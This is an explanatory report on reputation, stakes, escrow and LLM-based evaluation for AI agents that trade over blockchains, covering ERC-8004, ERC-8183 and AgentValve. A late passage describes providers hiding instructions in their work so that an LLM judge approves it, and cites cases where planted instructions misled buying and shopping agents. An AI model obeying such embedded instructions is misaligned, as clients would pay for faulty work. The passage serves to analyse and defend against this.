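Fixed scales would be the easiest improvement, and some developers have already made such changes. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer of CardZero, a payment wallet for agents, describes a separate pair of registries in which each record carries the hash of a published set of scoring rules. A reader can select records made under the same rules, so that a 4 out of 5 isn't averaged with an 86 out of 100. The contract does not calculate an overall score.

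A median would stop an attack that relies on one extreme rating. If someone adds a rating of 130 to the summariser's ratings of 70, 80, 80 and 90, the median stays at 80. A median protects less against many ordinary-looking ratings. Adding three ratings of 100 raises the median to 90, while it takes four to raise the mean that far. On Base, where flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the feedback, the median would often be whatever score they had chosen.

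A limit on ratings per reviewer would prevent cases like one on Base, where a single reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. An attacker could get around it with more wallets, since a new wallet costs almost nothing to create. A limit on ratings from wallets with the same funder would make that harder, but it would also restrict honest clients who funded their wallets through the same exchange.

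Requiring proof of payment would have the largest effect, because few existing records could meet the requirement. Xiong and colleagues suggest checking that the payment went to the rated agent's registered wallet before the reviewer posted the rating. But of the 669 payments they traced on Base, 668 went to a shared escrow contract, which holds a client's money until the job ends. The escrow pays providers at addresses that do not match the wallets registered under ERC-8004. The check would therefore reject almost all of these records, including any from real clients, unless the escrow also reported which agent did the work.

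A provider can also pay itself. If it hires its own agent through an escrow service that keeps 5%, it gets back $95 of every $100 and has a verifiable payment to cite. Weighting feedback by the amount paid makes this more expensive, but the provider's cost depends on the fee, not the full price.

Payment also isn't evidence of the work's quality. A client that misses an error, as the planner did in Mittal's example, could make a real payment and leave a rating of 100.

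### Changes since May 2026

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team and revised the paper after hearing back. In the revised version, they still write that the systems for filtering and combining feedback have yet to emerge. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate study of Ethereum by OB-David, uses data up to 9 June and finds that more active agents tend to have higher adjusted reputations. This may be because active agents are better, or because their owners put more effort into collecting reviews.

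Existing scoring services differ in how they treat reviewers. Helixa, which scores agents on Base, ignores the raw average and calculates its own score. HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*, a specification for another index of agents, collects an average rating and a count of feedback. Readers can't tell from those two numbers alone whether one person wrote all the reviews.

QuickNode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* combines four scores. Feedback counts for 50%, resistance to Sybil reviews for 20%, and validation and reliability for 15% each. On networks with no validation registry, QuickNode divides validation's 15% among the other three in proportion to their weights, so feedback counts for about 59%, Sybil resistance for 24% and reliability for 18%. On such a network, an agent with 100 for feedback, 100 for reliability and 0 for Sybil resistance would score 76. An agent praised only by Sybil identities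 could therefore look fairly good, unless the feedback score already discounts suspicious reviewers.

The validation registry could provide a check on whether the work was correct, which client feedback lacks. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry on the main networks of the three chains during their study. It is unclear whether one has opened there since, and QuickNode's formula still allows for networks without one.

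*ERC-8294*, a draft extension to ERC-8004, would let a network of independent validators replace a single validator, which an agent's owner could bribe. Ethereum's *ERC-8126 AI Agent Verification* is a separate standard under which verification providers check details such as an agent's wallet history.

Validation results could also use incompatible scales. In the *ERC-8004* thread, the operator of one validator says that the validator judges whether a proposed action is sensible, and that its response of 78 means 78% confidence in that judgement. A validator that reruns a calculation would post 100 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. An average of the two would mean very little, so the operator proposes standard tags to distinguish them.

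Only the agent's owner or an authorised manager can request validation, and whoever requests it also chooses the validator. The summariser's provider could therefore build a perfect validation record by submitting only the summaries it was surest of.

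## Reputation when an identity can be discarded: penalties, stakes and credit limits

Even if every rating in a registry such as ERC-8004 came from a real client and was correct, a provider with an excellent record could still take a client's money and deliver nothing. Whether the record deters this depends on how much future business the provider would lose and how easily it could start again under a new name.

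### What a good record was worth on eBay

The best evidence on the value of a track record comes from human sellers. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment with an established dealer in vintage postcards. He prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one of each pair, chosen at random, under his own highly rated name and the other under a newly created one. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his own name, by 8.1% of the selling price. The 2003 working paper of the same title had put the difference at 7.6%.

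Earlier studies had compared different sellers, so a higher price might have reflected better goods or a more attractive page. Here the same man sold similar postcards on similar pages, which makes the record the likely cause.

An 8.1% price advantage is small compared with what a seller can gain by cheating. On a $15 lot, the advantage is worth about $1.20, while a seller who keeps the payment and sends nothing gains $15. If he then had to trade under a new name at the lower price, he would have to sell 13 more lots before his losses exceeded that gain. A dealer with years of sales ahead therefore has good reason to stay honest, but one about to retire has much less.

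Resnick and colleagues also compared new sellers who had one or two complaints with new sellers who had none, and found no difference in what buyers would pay. A new seller with two complaints would therefore have gained little by changing names.

### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

eBay sellers could drop a bad record by registering again. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled what happens when this costs nothing. Players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheats get 0. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, and in each round some players leave and newcomers replace them.

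If players can't change names, everyone can keep cooperating. A player who cheats gets 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. In the next round its partner cheats it in return, so it gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Cheating therefore has no expected net gain as long as the player has at least an even chance of playing the next round.

If new names are free, a player who cheats can return under a new one and escape punishment, as long as others cooperate with newcomers. Established players can prevent this by treating all newcomers badly for a while, including honest ones. Friedman and Resnick call this making newcomers "pay their dues".

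Friedman and Resnick looked for a gentler rule than distrusting newcomers. Under one alternative, everyone trusts newcomers until somebody cheats, after which nobody cooperates again. This threat works in theory, but a single malicious player or typing mistake ends all cooperation. They prove that, once a small share of players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than distrusting newcomers does.

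The result applies even to an excellent new summariser. Passing a known-answer test can show that it is competent, but can't rule out that its owner is a cheat returning under another name. An entry fee would let clients trust newcomers at once, because every new name would cost money, but it would also keep out honest providers who expect to earn less than the fee.

### When cheating pays

The following figures are an illustration. An honest provider earns $10 a period and values each period's income at 0.9 times that of the period before. Its identity is therefore worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = $100. If it cheats, it takes a one-off gain G and starts the next period with a fresh identity worth $60, which is worth 0.9 × 60 = $54 today. Cheating pays if:

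G + 54 > 100, or G > $46

If the provider also loses a stake of S dollars, cheating pays only when the gain G exceeds 46 + S dollars, so a $50 stake raises the threshold to $96. A cheaper restart lowers it. If a fresh identity were worth $90, cheating without a stake would pay whenever the gain exceeded $19.

This assumes that clients always catch the cheat. Suppose they catch it with probability p, and that otherwise it keeps its identity and works honestly from then on. Cheating then pays if:

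G > 10 + p(36 + S)

At p = 0.2, the $50 stake deters only gains of up to about $27. The stake would have to rise to $394 to deter a gain of $96 again. Deterring confident but wrong answers would therefore take very large stakes.

### How a better reputation can tempt

The illustration keeps G fixed, but clients entrust more money to a provider with a good reputation, which gives it more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this effect in its model. It describes a provider's record with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, F, measures how good the ratings are, and the maturity, M, measures how much evidence supports them. Together they determine v, the value of the business clients entrust to the provider in each period. For example, an average rating of 95 from 500 clients brings in more business than the same average from five.

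In each period, the provider compares two values:

- Honest work: fv − asv − c(q) + βV(next record)
- Cheating: (θ − s)v − K + βV(record after cheating)

Here f is the provider's fee as a share of the business, and c(q) is the cost of working at quality q. Higher quality improves future ratings. A cheat can take a share θ of the business. The stake is a share s of the business, and a is the provider's cost per period of keeping one dollar of stake locked up. K is the cost of restarting, β is the weight on the next period's income, and V is the value of a given record.

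The equations have a simple solution when records change very slowly. An honest provider without a stake then earns fv in every period, worth fv/(1 − β) in total. A better reputation makes the provider more tempted to cheat if θ is greater than f/(1 − β), and more careful if θ is smaller.

Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6% and let a cheat take 70%. If the most business a provider can attract is $1,000 a period, their other settings correspond to a restart cost of $50 and $10 of business for a fresh identity. Their formula then gives the following values:

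| Business per period | Weight on next period (β) | Value of honest work | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0.9 | $180 | $165 |
| $1,000 | 0.9 | $600 | $655 |
| $300 | 0.95 | $360 | $171 |
| $1,000 | 0.95 | $1,200 | $661 |

At β = 0.9, the provider stays honest while its business is small and cheats once its business passes about $446. A client who sends it a large job because of its long, honest record would be making a mistake. At β = 0.95, the provider never cheats. β depends partly on how often clients arrive, so the same provider might be honest in a busy directory but cheat in a quiet one.

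The model takes clients' behaviour as given. Clients who understood the temptation would limit what they entrust to any one provider, however good its record.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, without assuming that records change slowly. The simple solution matched the full one closely when new evidence had a weight of 0.001 in the record, and became less accurate as they raised that weight to 0.2. They then measured the share of possible records at which a provider gains by cheating. That share fell when providers valued the future more, and generally fell as stakes rose.

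The gain from cheating was also generally smaller when a provider had to restart under a new identity than when it kept the old one with a lower score. A provider that keeps its identity also keeps its established record, which continues to attract business. For the most-rated agent in Xiong and colleagues' study, one honest rating of 0 would lower the average only from 99.9 to 99.8. A directory that has established serious misconduct would therefore deter more misconduct by wiping the provider's record than by adding a bad rating.

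### What a stake costs honest providers

In the example with β = 0.9, a stake of 10% would be enough to keep the $1,000 provider honest. If each dollar of stake costs 3 cents a period to lock up, cheating is worth $555 and honest work $570. Without the prospect of future business, the stake would have to be about 61% to deter cheating. A record and a stake therefore work better together, because the record greatly reduces the deposit needed.

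The honest provider also pays for this deterrence, losing $3 of its $60 fee each period because it has $100 locked up. A provider that cheats loses the stake once, while an honest one bears the cost of holding it for as long as it trades, a total of a/(1 − β) per dollar staked. If that total is more than a dollar, the stake costs the honest provider more than a cheat would forfeit. Gatta and colleagues show that a larger stake can then increase the temptation to cheat for providers with a lot of business. In their slow-changing case, a larger stake never makes an honest provider start cheating, but this result assumes that holding the stake costs less than the fee brings in.

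Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. They make each job less profitable, so a provider has less reason to spend money on earning better ratings. In the model, a larger stake never increases an honest provider's effort and can reduce it. If a directory demanded large deposits from contract summarisers, theft might therefore become less common, but the summarisers might misread more clauses.

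Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They also suggest lowering the cost of holding the stake by paying interest on it or by accepting assets that the provider has little other use for.

### Scores that resist Sybil identities

All of this assumes an accurate record, which Sybil identities can corrupt. One defence is to give more weight to ratings from participants who are themselves well rated. EigenTrust, an algorithm that Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, does this by passing trust along ratings:

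tⱼ = (1 − d) × (c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + …) + d × pⱼ

The score of participant j is tⱼ, and cᵢⱼ is the share of i's trust that goes to j. A few participants that everyone trusts from the start receive fixed shares pⱼ, and d is the weight on those shares. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores settle. Fifty Sybils that rate only each other get a score of zero, because no trust reaches them from outside.

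A provider that honest clients rate can still inflate its score. Suppose they pass it 1 point of trust and d is 0.2, so its score is 0.8. It creates one Sybil, and the two give all their trust to each other. The Sybil then returns 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the provider's score to it in each round. If the honest clients' scores hardly change, the provider's score rises to 0.8/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.2. Adding more Sybils of the same kind doesn't raise it further.

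Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that Sybils can defeat any symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the participants are. An attacker can build a complete copy of the network out of Sybils. The copy of the best-rated participant then has the same pattern of ratings around it as the original, so it gets the same score.

A rule can avoid this by starting from a particular participant, such as the client. For example, it can treat ratings as pipes of limited width and score a provider by how much could flow to it from the client. Sybils can add pipes among themselves, but anything that reaches them must still flow through the pipes that honest participants built. The drawback is that a provider no longer has a single public score, since each client may calculate a different one.

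### AgentValve's limits on payments

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) uses the same idea to limit how much clients can pay a provider. The system keeps a network of links on a blockchain, and each link records how much money one agent trusts another with. A client can pay a provider only if chains of links between them have enough unused capacity.

Suppose firm A has a $100 link to firm B, and B has a $30 link to a contract summariser. A has no link of its own to the summariser but wants to pay it $20. The payment goes through in four steps:

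1. A's software, or a service it uses, finds the chain from A through B to the summariser.
2. A smart contract checks that both links have $20 free.
3. In one transaction, the contract pays the summariser and reserves $20 on each link, so that no other payment can use that capacity.
4. A rates the work, and the contract updates the links.

| A's rating | A to B | B to summariser | A to summariser |
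|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $100 | $30 | $20 (new) |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | $100 | $30 | None |
| Negative | $80 | $10 | None |

A negative rating reduces what A and others can lose to the summariser later, but it does not recover the money already lost. It also reduces A's link to B, because B's trust in the summariser was misplaced.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, at any moment, the most that honest agents can lose to all dishonest agents together is the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones. In the example, that is $30. If the summariser creates 10,000 Sybils and gives them million-dollar links to each other, A and B still can't pay the group more than $30.

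The limit applies at any one moment, not to losses over time. After rating the summariser positively, A can pay it $50, $20 directly and $30 through B. A provider can build up links through many honest jobs and then use all those links to cheat at once, much as in the model of Gatta and colleagues. If A misses an error in a summary, it may leave a positive rating and so increase what it can lose next time.

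Dishonest clients can also attack the network by leaving negative ratings that use up honest agents' links. To get links into the honest part of the network, they must first pay honest providers and rate them positively. If a chain can have at most six links, each dollar paid this way can destroy at most $5 of capacity between honest agents. The attack can cost less than the amount paid if the attacker wanted the services anyway or gets a refund.

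### How many payments get through

In tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Under two simple scoring rules that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, it grew in proportion to the number of Sybils. Neither rule had any defence against Sybils, so the tests mainly confirm that the software follows the proof.

The more informative test measured how many honest payments the limits would block. The researchers built a network of 1,055 owners of registered agents from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They counted every past transfer between two owners as a satisfied purchase, which probably overstates the trust between them. They tried 100 payments of up to about $12, each between two owners connected by a chain of links in the network.

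| Longest chain allowed | Most chains per payment | Payments that went through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 links | 1 | 13% |
| 6 links | 4 | 41% |
| 10 links | 8 | 50% |

The links lacked the capacity for 44% of the payments, regardless of the rules. Even these results overstate how well the system works, because chains connected only 1.8% of all possible pairs of payer and recipient. Fewer than one payment in 100 between randomly chosen owners would go through. The network also depended heavily on a few links, and removing the most important one disconnected 11.8% of the connected pairs.

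Real clients don't pick providers at random, however. In the Ethereum data, 87% of transfers repeated an earlier one between the same two owners, and one direct link between them could carry such payments. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, every payment went through under the loosest limits in the table. AgentValve could therefore work well for regular customers now, and for strangers if the market becomes much denser. The present network works worst for clients like the planner in Mittal's example, which wants to hire a summariser it has never used.

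Transaction fees are also an obstacle for small jobs. A payment over a single direct link costs between $0.04 and $0.21, which is 2% to about 10% of the price of a $2 summary.

### What honest newcomers lose

A new provider has no links, so nobody can pay it. AgentValve solves this with "TrustRoots", agents it assumes are honest. A newcomer pays a nonrefundable fee, and a TrustRoot with enough budget gives it a link of the same value. A summariser that pays $20 gets a $20 link and can have up to ten $2 jobs open at once. It has to complete ten jobs to earn back the fee.

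A cheat pays the same fee. If it pays $20 and steals $20, it gains nothing, so it has no reason to keep returning under new names. This fails if clients don't report the theft before the deadline, because the cheat can then reuse the capacity.

The fee is a cash version of the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. Its advantage is that newcomers know the price in advance and don't have to accept bad treatment for an unknown time. But careful and careless providers pay the same amount, and the fee is hardest on those with little money. AgentValve also depends on choosing honest TrustRoots, so whoever chooses them has considerable power over who can enter the market.

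### Who establishes misconduct

Gatta and colleagues assume that a provider that cheats always forfeits its stake, but they do not specify who decides whether it cheated. Some misconduct is easy to establish. If a provider promises delivery by noon and the ledger records no delivery, a smart contract can take the stake automatically. It is much harder to establish that a provider misread an indemnification clause or leaked information to a competitor.

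AgentValve lets the client alone judge the work. This is tolerable because a false complaint reduces the provider's capacity rather than taking its money, and it reduces the client's own links too. If a client's word were enough to take a stake, the client could demand a refund by threatening to complain. If the provider had to agree, it would never lose its stake. A stake therefore needs a third party to judge the work, which raises the same difficulties as payment on acceptance.

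The third party's mistakes also matter more as the stake grows. In the earlier illustration, a 20% chance of detection required a stake of $394. If the third party wrongly convicted an honest provider in 1% of periods, the provider would lose an average of $3.94 of the $10 it earns each period. Its identity would then be worth less to it, so it would have less reason to stay honest.

### Whom a penalty deters

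Gatta and colleagues describe an agent that weighs its future income, but when the agent is a language model, its operator owns the stake and receives the fees. A penalty therefore works mainly by giving the operator a reason to choose a better model, test it, restrict what it can do and monitor it. The penalty may also affect the model's behaviour if the operator mentions the stake in the instructions, though the model might ignore or misinterpret them.

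A penalty can therefore reduce accidents as well as fraud, provided the operator can act to prevent the accidents. If a summariser gets worse because another company changed the underlying model, the operator can switch models or test more often. The company that changed the model loses nothing directly, and has a reason to respond only if enough operators leave.

Penalties are also weaker when one operator runs several agents and each has its own record. This is common. In AgentValve's Ethereum network, 57.9% of owners controlled more than one agent. Suppose an operator has five agents like the one in the illustration. If only the cheating agent loses its record, cheating is profitable when it brings in more than $46. If all five lose their records, the operator compares the $500 it expects from staying honest with what it gets by cheating, which is the gain G, $40 from the other four agents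 in that period, and five fresh identities worth a total of $270 today. Cheating is then profitable only if G exceeds $190.

Linking the records requires knowing who operates each agent, and a cheat will try to hide this. Friedman and Resnick proposed linking records with certificates that don't reveal the holder's identity. An issuer gives each person only one certificate for each "arena", such as a group of related websites, so a cheat can't get a replacement. If a directory required an operator to use the same certificate for all its agents, the agents would share one record. The issuer would still have to stop people from obtaining a second certificate through a friend or a new company.

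If an operator's five agents share a record, one agent's fault also damages the reputation of the other four. That makes sense if the operator ordered a theft or neglected all its agents. But if the fault was an isolated software error, clients would lose four reliable summarisers and learn little about the operator's honesty.

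## Payment on acceptance: escrow and the evaluator's judgement

A provider loses its stake after it has cheated. With escrow, the client first pays a neutral holder, who pays the provider only when an evaluator accepts the work. A provider that delivers nothing should therefore not be paid, whatever its name or record. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), proposed in February and still a draft, describes a standard smart contract for this. How well escrow works depends mainly on the evaluator.

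### One job through ERC-8183

Suppose a law firm's planning agent offers the Clause Summariser $20 to summarise the indemnification clauses in a supply agreement. The job goes through five steps:

1. The client creates the job. It names an evaluator, sets a deadline and describes the work. It can name the provider now or after collecting bids.
2. The client and the provider agree on the price, and the client pays $20 into the smart contract. The job moves from "Open" to "Funded".
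3. The provider submits a reference to its work, such as a hash of the summary, and the job becomes "Submitted".
4. The evaluator marks the job "Completed" or "Rejected". The smart contract then pays the provider, minus any fees, or refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a full refund, and the job becomes "Expired".

| State | What the client can do | What the provider can do | What the evaluator can do |
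|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Pay or cancel | Propose a price | Nothing |
| Funded | Claim a refund after the deadline | Submit the work | Reject |
| Submitted | Claim a refund after the deadline | Wait | Accept or reject |

The other three states are final, and the standard has no procedure for disputes.

The client cannot withdraw its money before the deadline, which protects a provider that has started work. But the standard lets the client name itself as evaluator, which removes this protection. The law firm could read the summary, reject it and keep both the summary and the $20. It could also do nothing and collect the refund after the deadline. The provider also loses its fee if a separate evaluator fails to respond before the deadline.

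A separate evaluator has drawbacks even when nobody disagrees. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum asked why a satisfied client cannot release the money itself, which would be faster and more private.

The sample code published with the standard also gives the evaluator a reason to approve, because it can pay the evaluator a share of the price, but only when the job is completed. With a 5% share, the evaluator would earn $1 for accepting the summary and nothing for rejecting it. One evaluator service described in the *ERC-8183* thread has replaced its percentage with a fixed fee per evaluation, which removes the bias if the service also collects the fee when it rejects work.

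### Use so far, and a test with faulty evaluators

ERC-8183 builds on Virtuals Protocol's Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), in which an evaluator agent assesses the work before the escrow pays. The ERC-8183 jobs that participants describe in the thread are small trials. One had a one-dollar budget and was awaiting evaluation, and the service with the fixed fee was still on a test network.

In *SoK*, a study of how agents trade over blockchains, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran the ERC-8183 contract on local machines and deliberately introduced faults, such as false approvals and evaluators that never responded. The provider's task was to compute the hash of a document, which a program can check exactly. The table shows which submissions the escrow paid for before the deadline.

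| Evaluator | Bad work paid | Good work paid |
|---|---|---|
| An account whose owner decides freely | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that checks the hash, which only its operator can run | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, which the provider can also run | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

With the operator-run program, the escrow never paid for bad work, but providers of good work went unpaid when the operator stayed silent. To be paid, a good provider needs both a correct check and a way to make the check happen. The researchers chose the faults, so these figures don't measure how often real evaluators fail.

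Even an exact check can reject correct work over a formatting detail. Eight language models computed the right hash in all 64 attempts, but only 55 answers followed the required format. A short program that extracted the hash from the text recovered the other nine.

### Four ways to verify a finished task

No simple program can tell whether a summary of a supply agreement is right. Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to verify a finished task:

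- **Direct inspection.** The client checks the result itself. For the summary, it has to reread the clauses.
- **Third-party audit.** A specialist agent, a certified expert or a panel checks the result for the client.
- **Cryptographic proof.** The provider proves that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input. The proof doesn't show that the program summarises contracts well.
- **Agreement among several judges.** Several agents assess the result, and those in the majority share a reward.

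Paying judges who vote with the majority encourages each one to give the answer the others are likely to give. This works if the correct answer is the easiest one for all of them to find. But if most models misread a clause in the same way, a judge that reads it correctly loses money.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that the provider put down a deposit and that the smart contract treat the work as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period. To challenge, the client must put down a matching deposit, and a panel of people or agents decides any dispute that software cannot settle. The provider is therefore paid even if the client never responds, whereas under ERC-8183 it is not paid if the evaluator does nothing. This is better for good providers, but a client that fails to notice a wrong summary in time loses its money. If the error is discovered later, it still damages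 the provider's reputation.

### Dividing a task until each part can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues recommend settling how to verify a task before delegating it. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify, the client should divide the task, and keep dividing until someone can verify each part. They call this "contract-first decomposition". The contract summary divides fairly well at first:

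| Part of the task | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Find clauses containing "indemnify" or "hold harmless" | Search the text |
| Quote each clause | Compare the quotation with the agreement |
| List the financial limits | Look for each figure in the quoted clause |
| State who indemnifies whom | Read one sentence beside the clause |
| Explain how the clauses work together | Read the whole agreement |

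This division saves time because a lawyer can compare five sentences with five quoted clauses in a few minutes, and a failed check shows where the mistake is.

The work in the last row is harder to check in parts. Suppose clause 9 makes the supplier indemnify the customer against claims by third parties, and clause 17 limits the supplier's total liability to $50,000, whatever the other clauses provide. A summary might describe both clauses correctly, and so pass a check of each part, but still wrongly conclude that the supplier will cover any claim in full.

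The client could ask about each pair of clauses separately, such as whether clause 17 limits clause 9, but an agreement with 40 clauses has 780 pairs, and some errors involve three clauses or a definition in an appendix. Omissions are also hard to detect. The text search would miss a clause under which the supplier "shall bear all costs" of certain claims, even though it may work as an indemnity.

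Small errors also add up, as they do along a chain of agents. If ten parts are each correct 98% of the time after checking, and their errors are independent, all ten will be correct only about 82% of the time. A client that sees a 98% pass rate for the parts could easily overestimate the reliability of the whole.

Tomašev and colleagues partly allow for this. They expect clients to assign some parts to people, and to do simple tasks themselves when the overhead of delegating would outweigh the benefit. But someone who can divide an agreement into the right questions already understands much of how it works, and the client may have hired the summariser because it lacked that understanding.

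### The client or a third party as evaluator

A client that evaluates the work itself knows best what it wanted, but it can also avoid paying anything by rejecting good work. Crapis and colleagues suggest recording the outcome of each job in ERC-8004, and counting an expired job slightly against a client that failed to evaluate or a provider that failed to submit. The ledger shows whether the provider submitted something, but a hash doesn't show whether the submission was a careful summary or an empty file, so other users can't tell from the ledger alone whether the client refused good work.

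A third party has no direct interest in the $20, but others can pay it to take a side. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in a security survey also titled *SoK*, list four ways to corrupt an evaluator:

- The provider bribes the evaluator.
- An attacker fills the pool of available evaluators with Sybil identities.
- One party secretly runs both the provider and the evaluator.
- An attacker interferes with the transaction that assigns the evaluator and inserts its own.

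Under ERC-8183 the client chooses the evaluator, so the evaluator may also favour the client to get more work. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread proposes drawing evaluators at random from a pool, with better odds for those who have deposited more money. The client could then no longer pick a friendly evaluator, and a corrupt evaluator could lose its deposit.

Sun and colleagues calculate how large such a deposit must be. If an attacker gains g from a false approval, needs t evaluators to approve, and each evaluator that does so has a probability q of losing its deposit b, bribery doesn't pay when:

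b > g/(tq)

For the $20 summary, with one evaluator and a 5% chance of a penalty, the deposit must exceed $400. If three evaluators must all approve, each must deposit more than $133. The formula assumes that someone can later show that the approval was wrong. If nobody rereads the agreement, q is zero and no deposit is large enough.

### How accurate are language models as judges?

A language model can evaluate a $2 summary cheaply enough to be worth using, but a lawyer usually costs too much. Sun and colleagues tested 14 models as judges on answers to 120 requests from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They chose 24 answers with each rating and counted those rated 3 or 4 as good, giving 48 good answers and 72 poor ones. A model approved an answer by scoring it 3 or higher.

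The table gives the results for four models from the Qwen family. The last column follows from the other two.

| Judge | Poor answers approved | Good answers not approved | Share of approved answers that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 of 72 | 4 of 48 | 44% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 of 72 | 17 of 48 | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 of 72 | 19 of 48 | 60% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 of 72 | 25 of 48 | 59% |

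Since 40% of all the answers were good, approval by the smallest model was almost no evidence that an answer was good. The larger models approved fewer poor answers but also rejected more good ones. Qwen3.6 Plus would have left more than half the providers of good answers unpaid.

Some models gave no verdict on some answers. GLM-5.3 produced no usable score for 39 answers, in 38 cases because its reasoning used up its 1,024-token limit. When the researchers passed the verdicts to the ERC-8183 contract, jobs without a verdict ended in a refund after the deadline. Across all the judges, a more tolerant way of reading the scores turned 91 of these refunds into verdicts. Of those verdicts, 67 led to payment, including 40 payments for poor answers.

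These results may not carry over to contracts. Helpfulness is partly a matter of opinion, and an answer rated 2 may be nearly as good as one rated 3. It could be easier for a judge to decide which party indemnifies the other, especially if the judge is given the clause. The sample also contained more poor answers than a good provider would deliver.

A judge also has to read text that the provider wrote, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that the provider can hide instructions in it, such as a line telling the judge to approve the work. Such instructions misled some of the buying agents in the Magentic Marketplace. Sun and colleagues cite another experiment in which planted instructions changed the rankings produced by a shopping agent built on Google's payment protocol, AP2. Dividing the task helps because a judge that receives one sentence and one clause reads less text in which a provider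 could hide an instruction.

### Why three judges can add less than three opinions

Suppose each judge approves 20% of bad summaries. If three judges err independently and the majority decides, they approve a bad summary 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³).

Now suppose the judges share some training data. On half of the bad summaries they all react in the same way, so all three are wrong 20% of the time. On the other half they err independently. The majority is then wrong 15.2% of the time:

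0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10.4% = 15.2%

| Number of judges | Wrong approvals, independent errors | Wrong approvals, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | Close to 10% |

Adding judges cannot remove the errors they all share. In this example, the correlation between any two judges' errors, ρ, is 0.5. Sun and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges:

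n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent ones, and even a thousand count as slightly fewer than two. The correlation has to be measured on bad work, because agreement about good summaries does not show whether the judges will miss the same mistakes.

Sun and colleagues' committees show how this can happen with real models. Qwen3.5 9B alone approved 19 poor answers. When Gemma 4 E4B also had to approve, 17 of them still passed. The other two were stopped only because Gemma gave no usable vote, so Gemma never voted against a poor answer that Qwen had approved. If Gemma approved 70% of poor answers regardless of Qwen's votes, it would approve all 17 only about 0.2% of the time. If it approved 90%, it would do so 17% of the time. The result therefore suggests shared errors, unless Gemma approves almost everything. Some of the agreement may also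 come from borderline answers that the human raters could have scored either way.

The voting rule made a large difference. Adding a third model, Ministral 3 3B, cut the number of approved poor answers from 17 to 13 when all three had to agree, but fewer good answers were approved too. When two votes out of three were enough, the number of approved poor answers doubled from 17 to 34. Larger committees did no better under majority voting. The typical committee approved 44 or 45 of the 72 poor answers whether it had one, three, five or seven local models. This is partly because the models share errors, but also because five of the eight local models approved more than half of the poor answers when judging alone, and a majority of such models will usually approve poor answers too.

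The developer of one evaluator reports in the *ERC-8183* thread that the evaluator used Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek to check a piece of work. Two confirmed it and one found the evidence insufficient. The evaluator rejected the work because it required more than two-thirds of the models to agree. Under a simple majority rule, the provider would have been paid. A provider should therefore know both who the judges are and how their votes are counted before it accepts a job.

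Clients can reduce shared errors by choosing judges that run on different models from the provider and from each other. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, agents that reviewed code from their own model were much too confident in it. However, an opaque judge from a different company may still run on the same model.

### Recording how strictly someone checked the work

A reputation record that counts every accepted job equally gives approval by Qwen3.5 2B the same weight as approval by a lawyer. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose recording the kind of check with each result. An entry would have seven parts:

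(agent, task, regime, outcome, strength, timestamp, integrity)

The regime describes what the evaluator checked, by what method, and what counted as success. The strength ranks the check by how informative it is and how hard it is to manipulate. For software, automatic inspection of the code ranks below running tests, which ranks below review by an expert who tries to break the software. The integrity field records later disputes, reversals and penalties.

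The system keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task. For a new job, it uses only the matching card and gives more weight to recent results and stronger checks. It uses the card to rank agents, limit their access to data, and decide how strictly to check the new work. Large files stay off the blockchain, which stores only the data needed to detect changes to them.

Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical choice between two agents for a security audit of software that controls $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, judged by automated tests. It has also done ten security audits, but only automatic scanners checked them. The second has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and experts confirmed an 85% success rate on the audits. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent, but AgentReputation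 ignores the debugging work and chooses the second.

The same separation would let the law firm see whether lawyers or a language model had accepted the summariser's earlier work, and whether that work involved indemnities or translations. But narrower cards each hold less evidence. A provider with 200 accepted jobs in 20 categories averages ten per card, and new providers have none.

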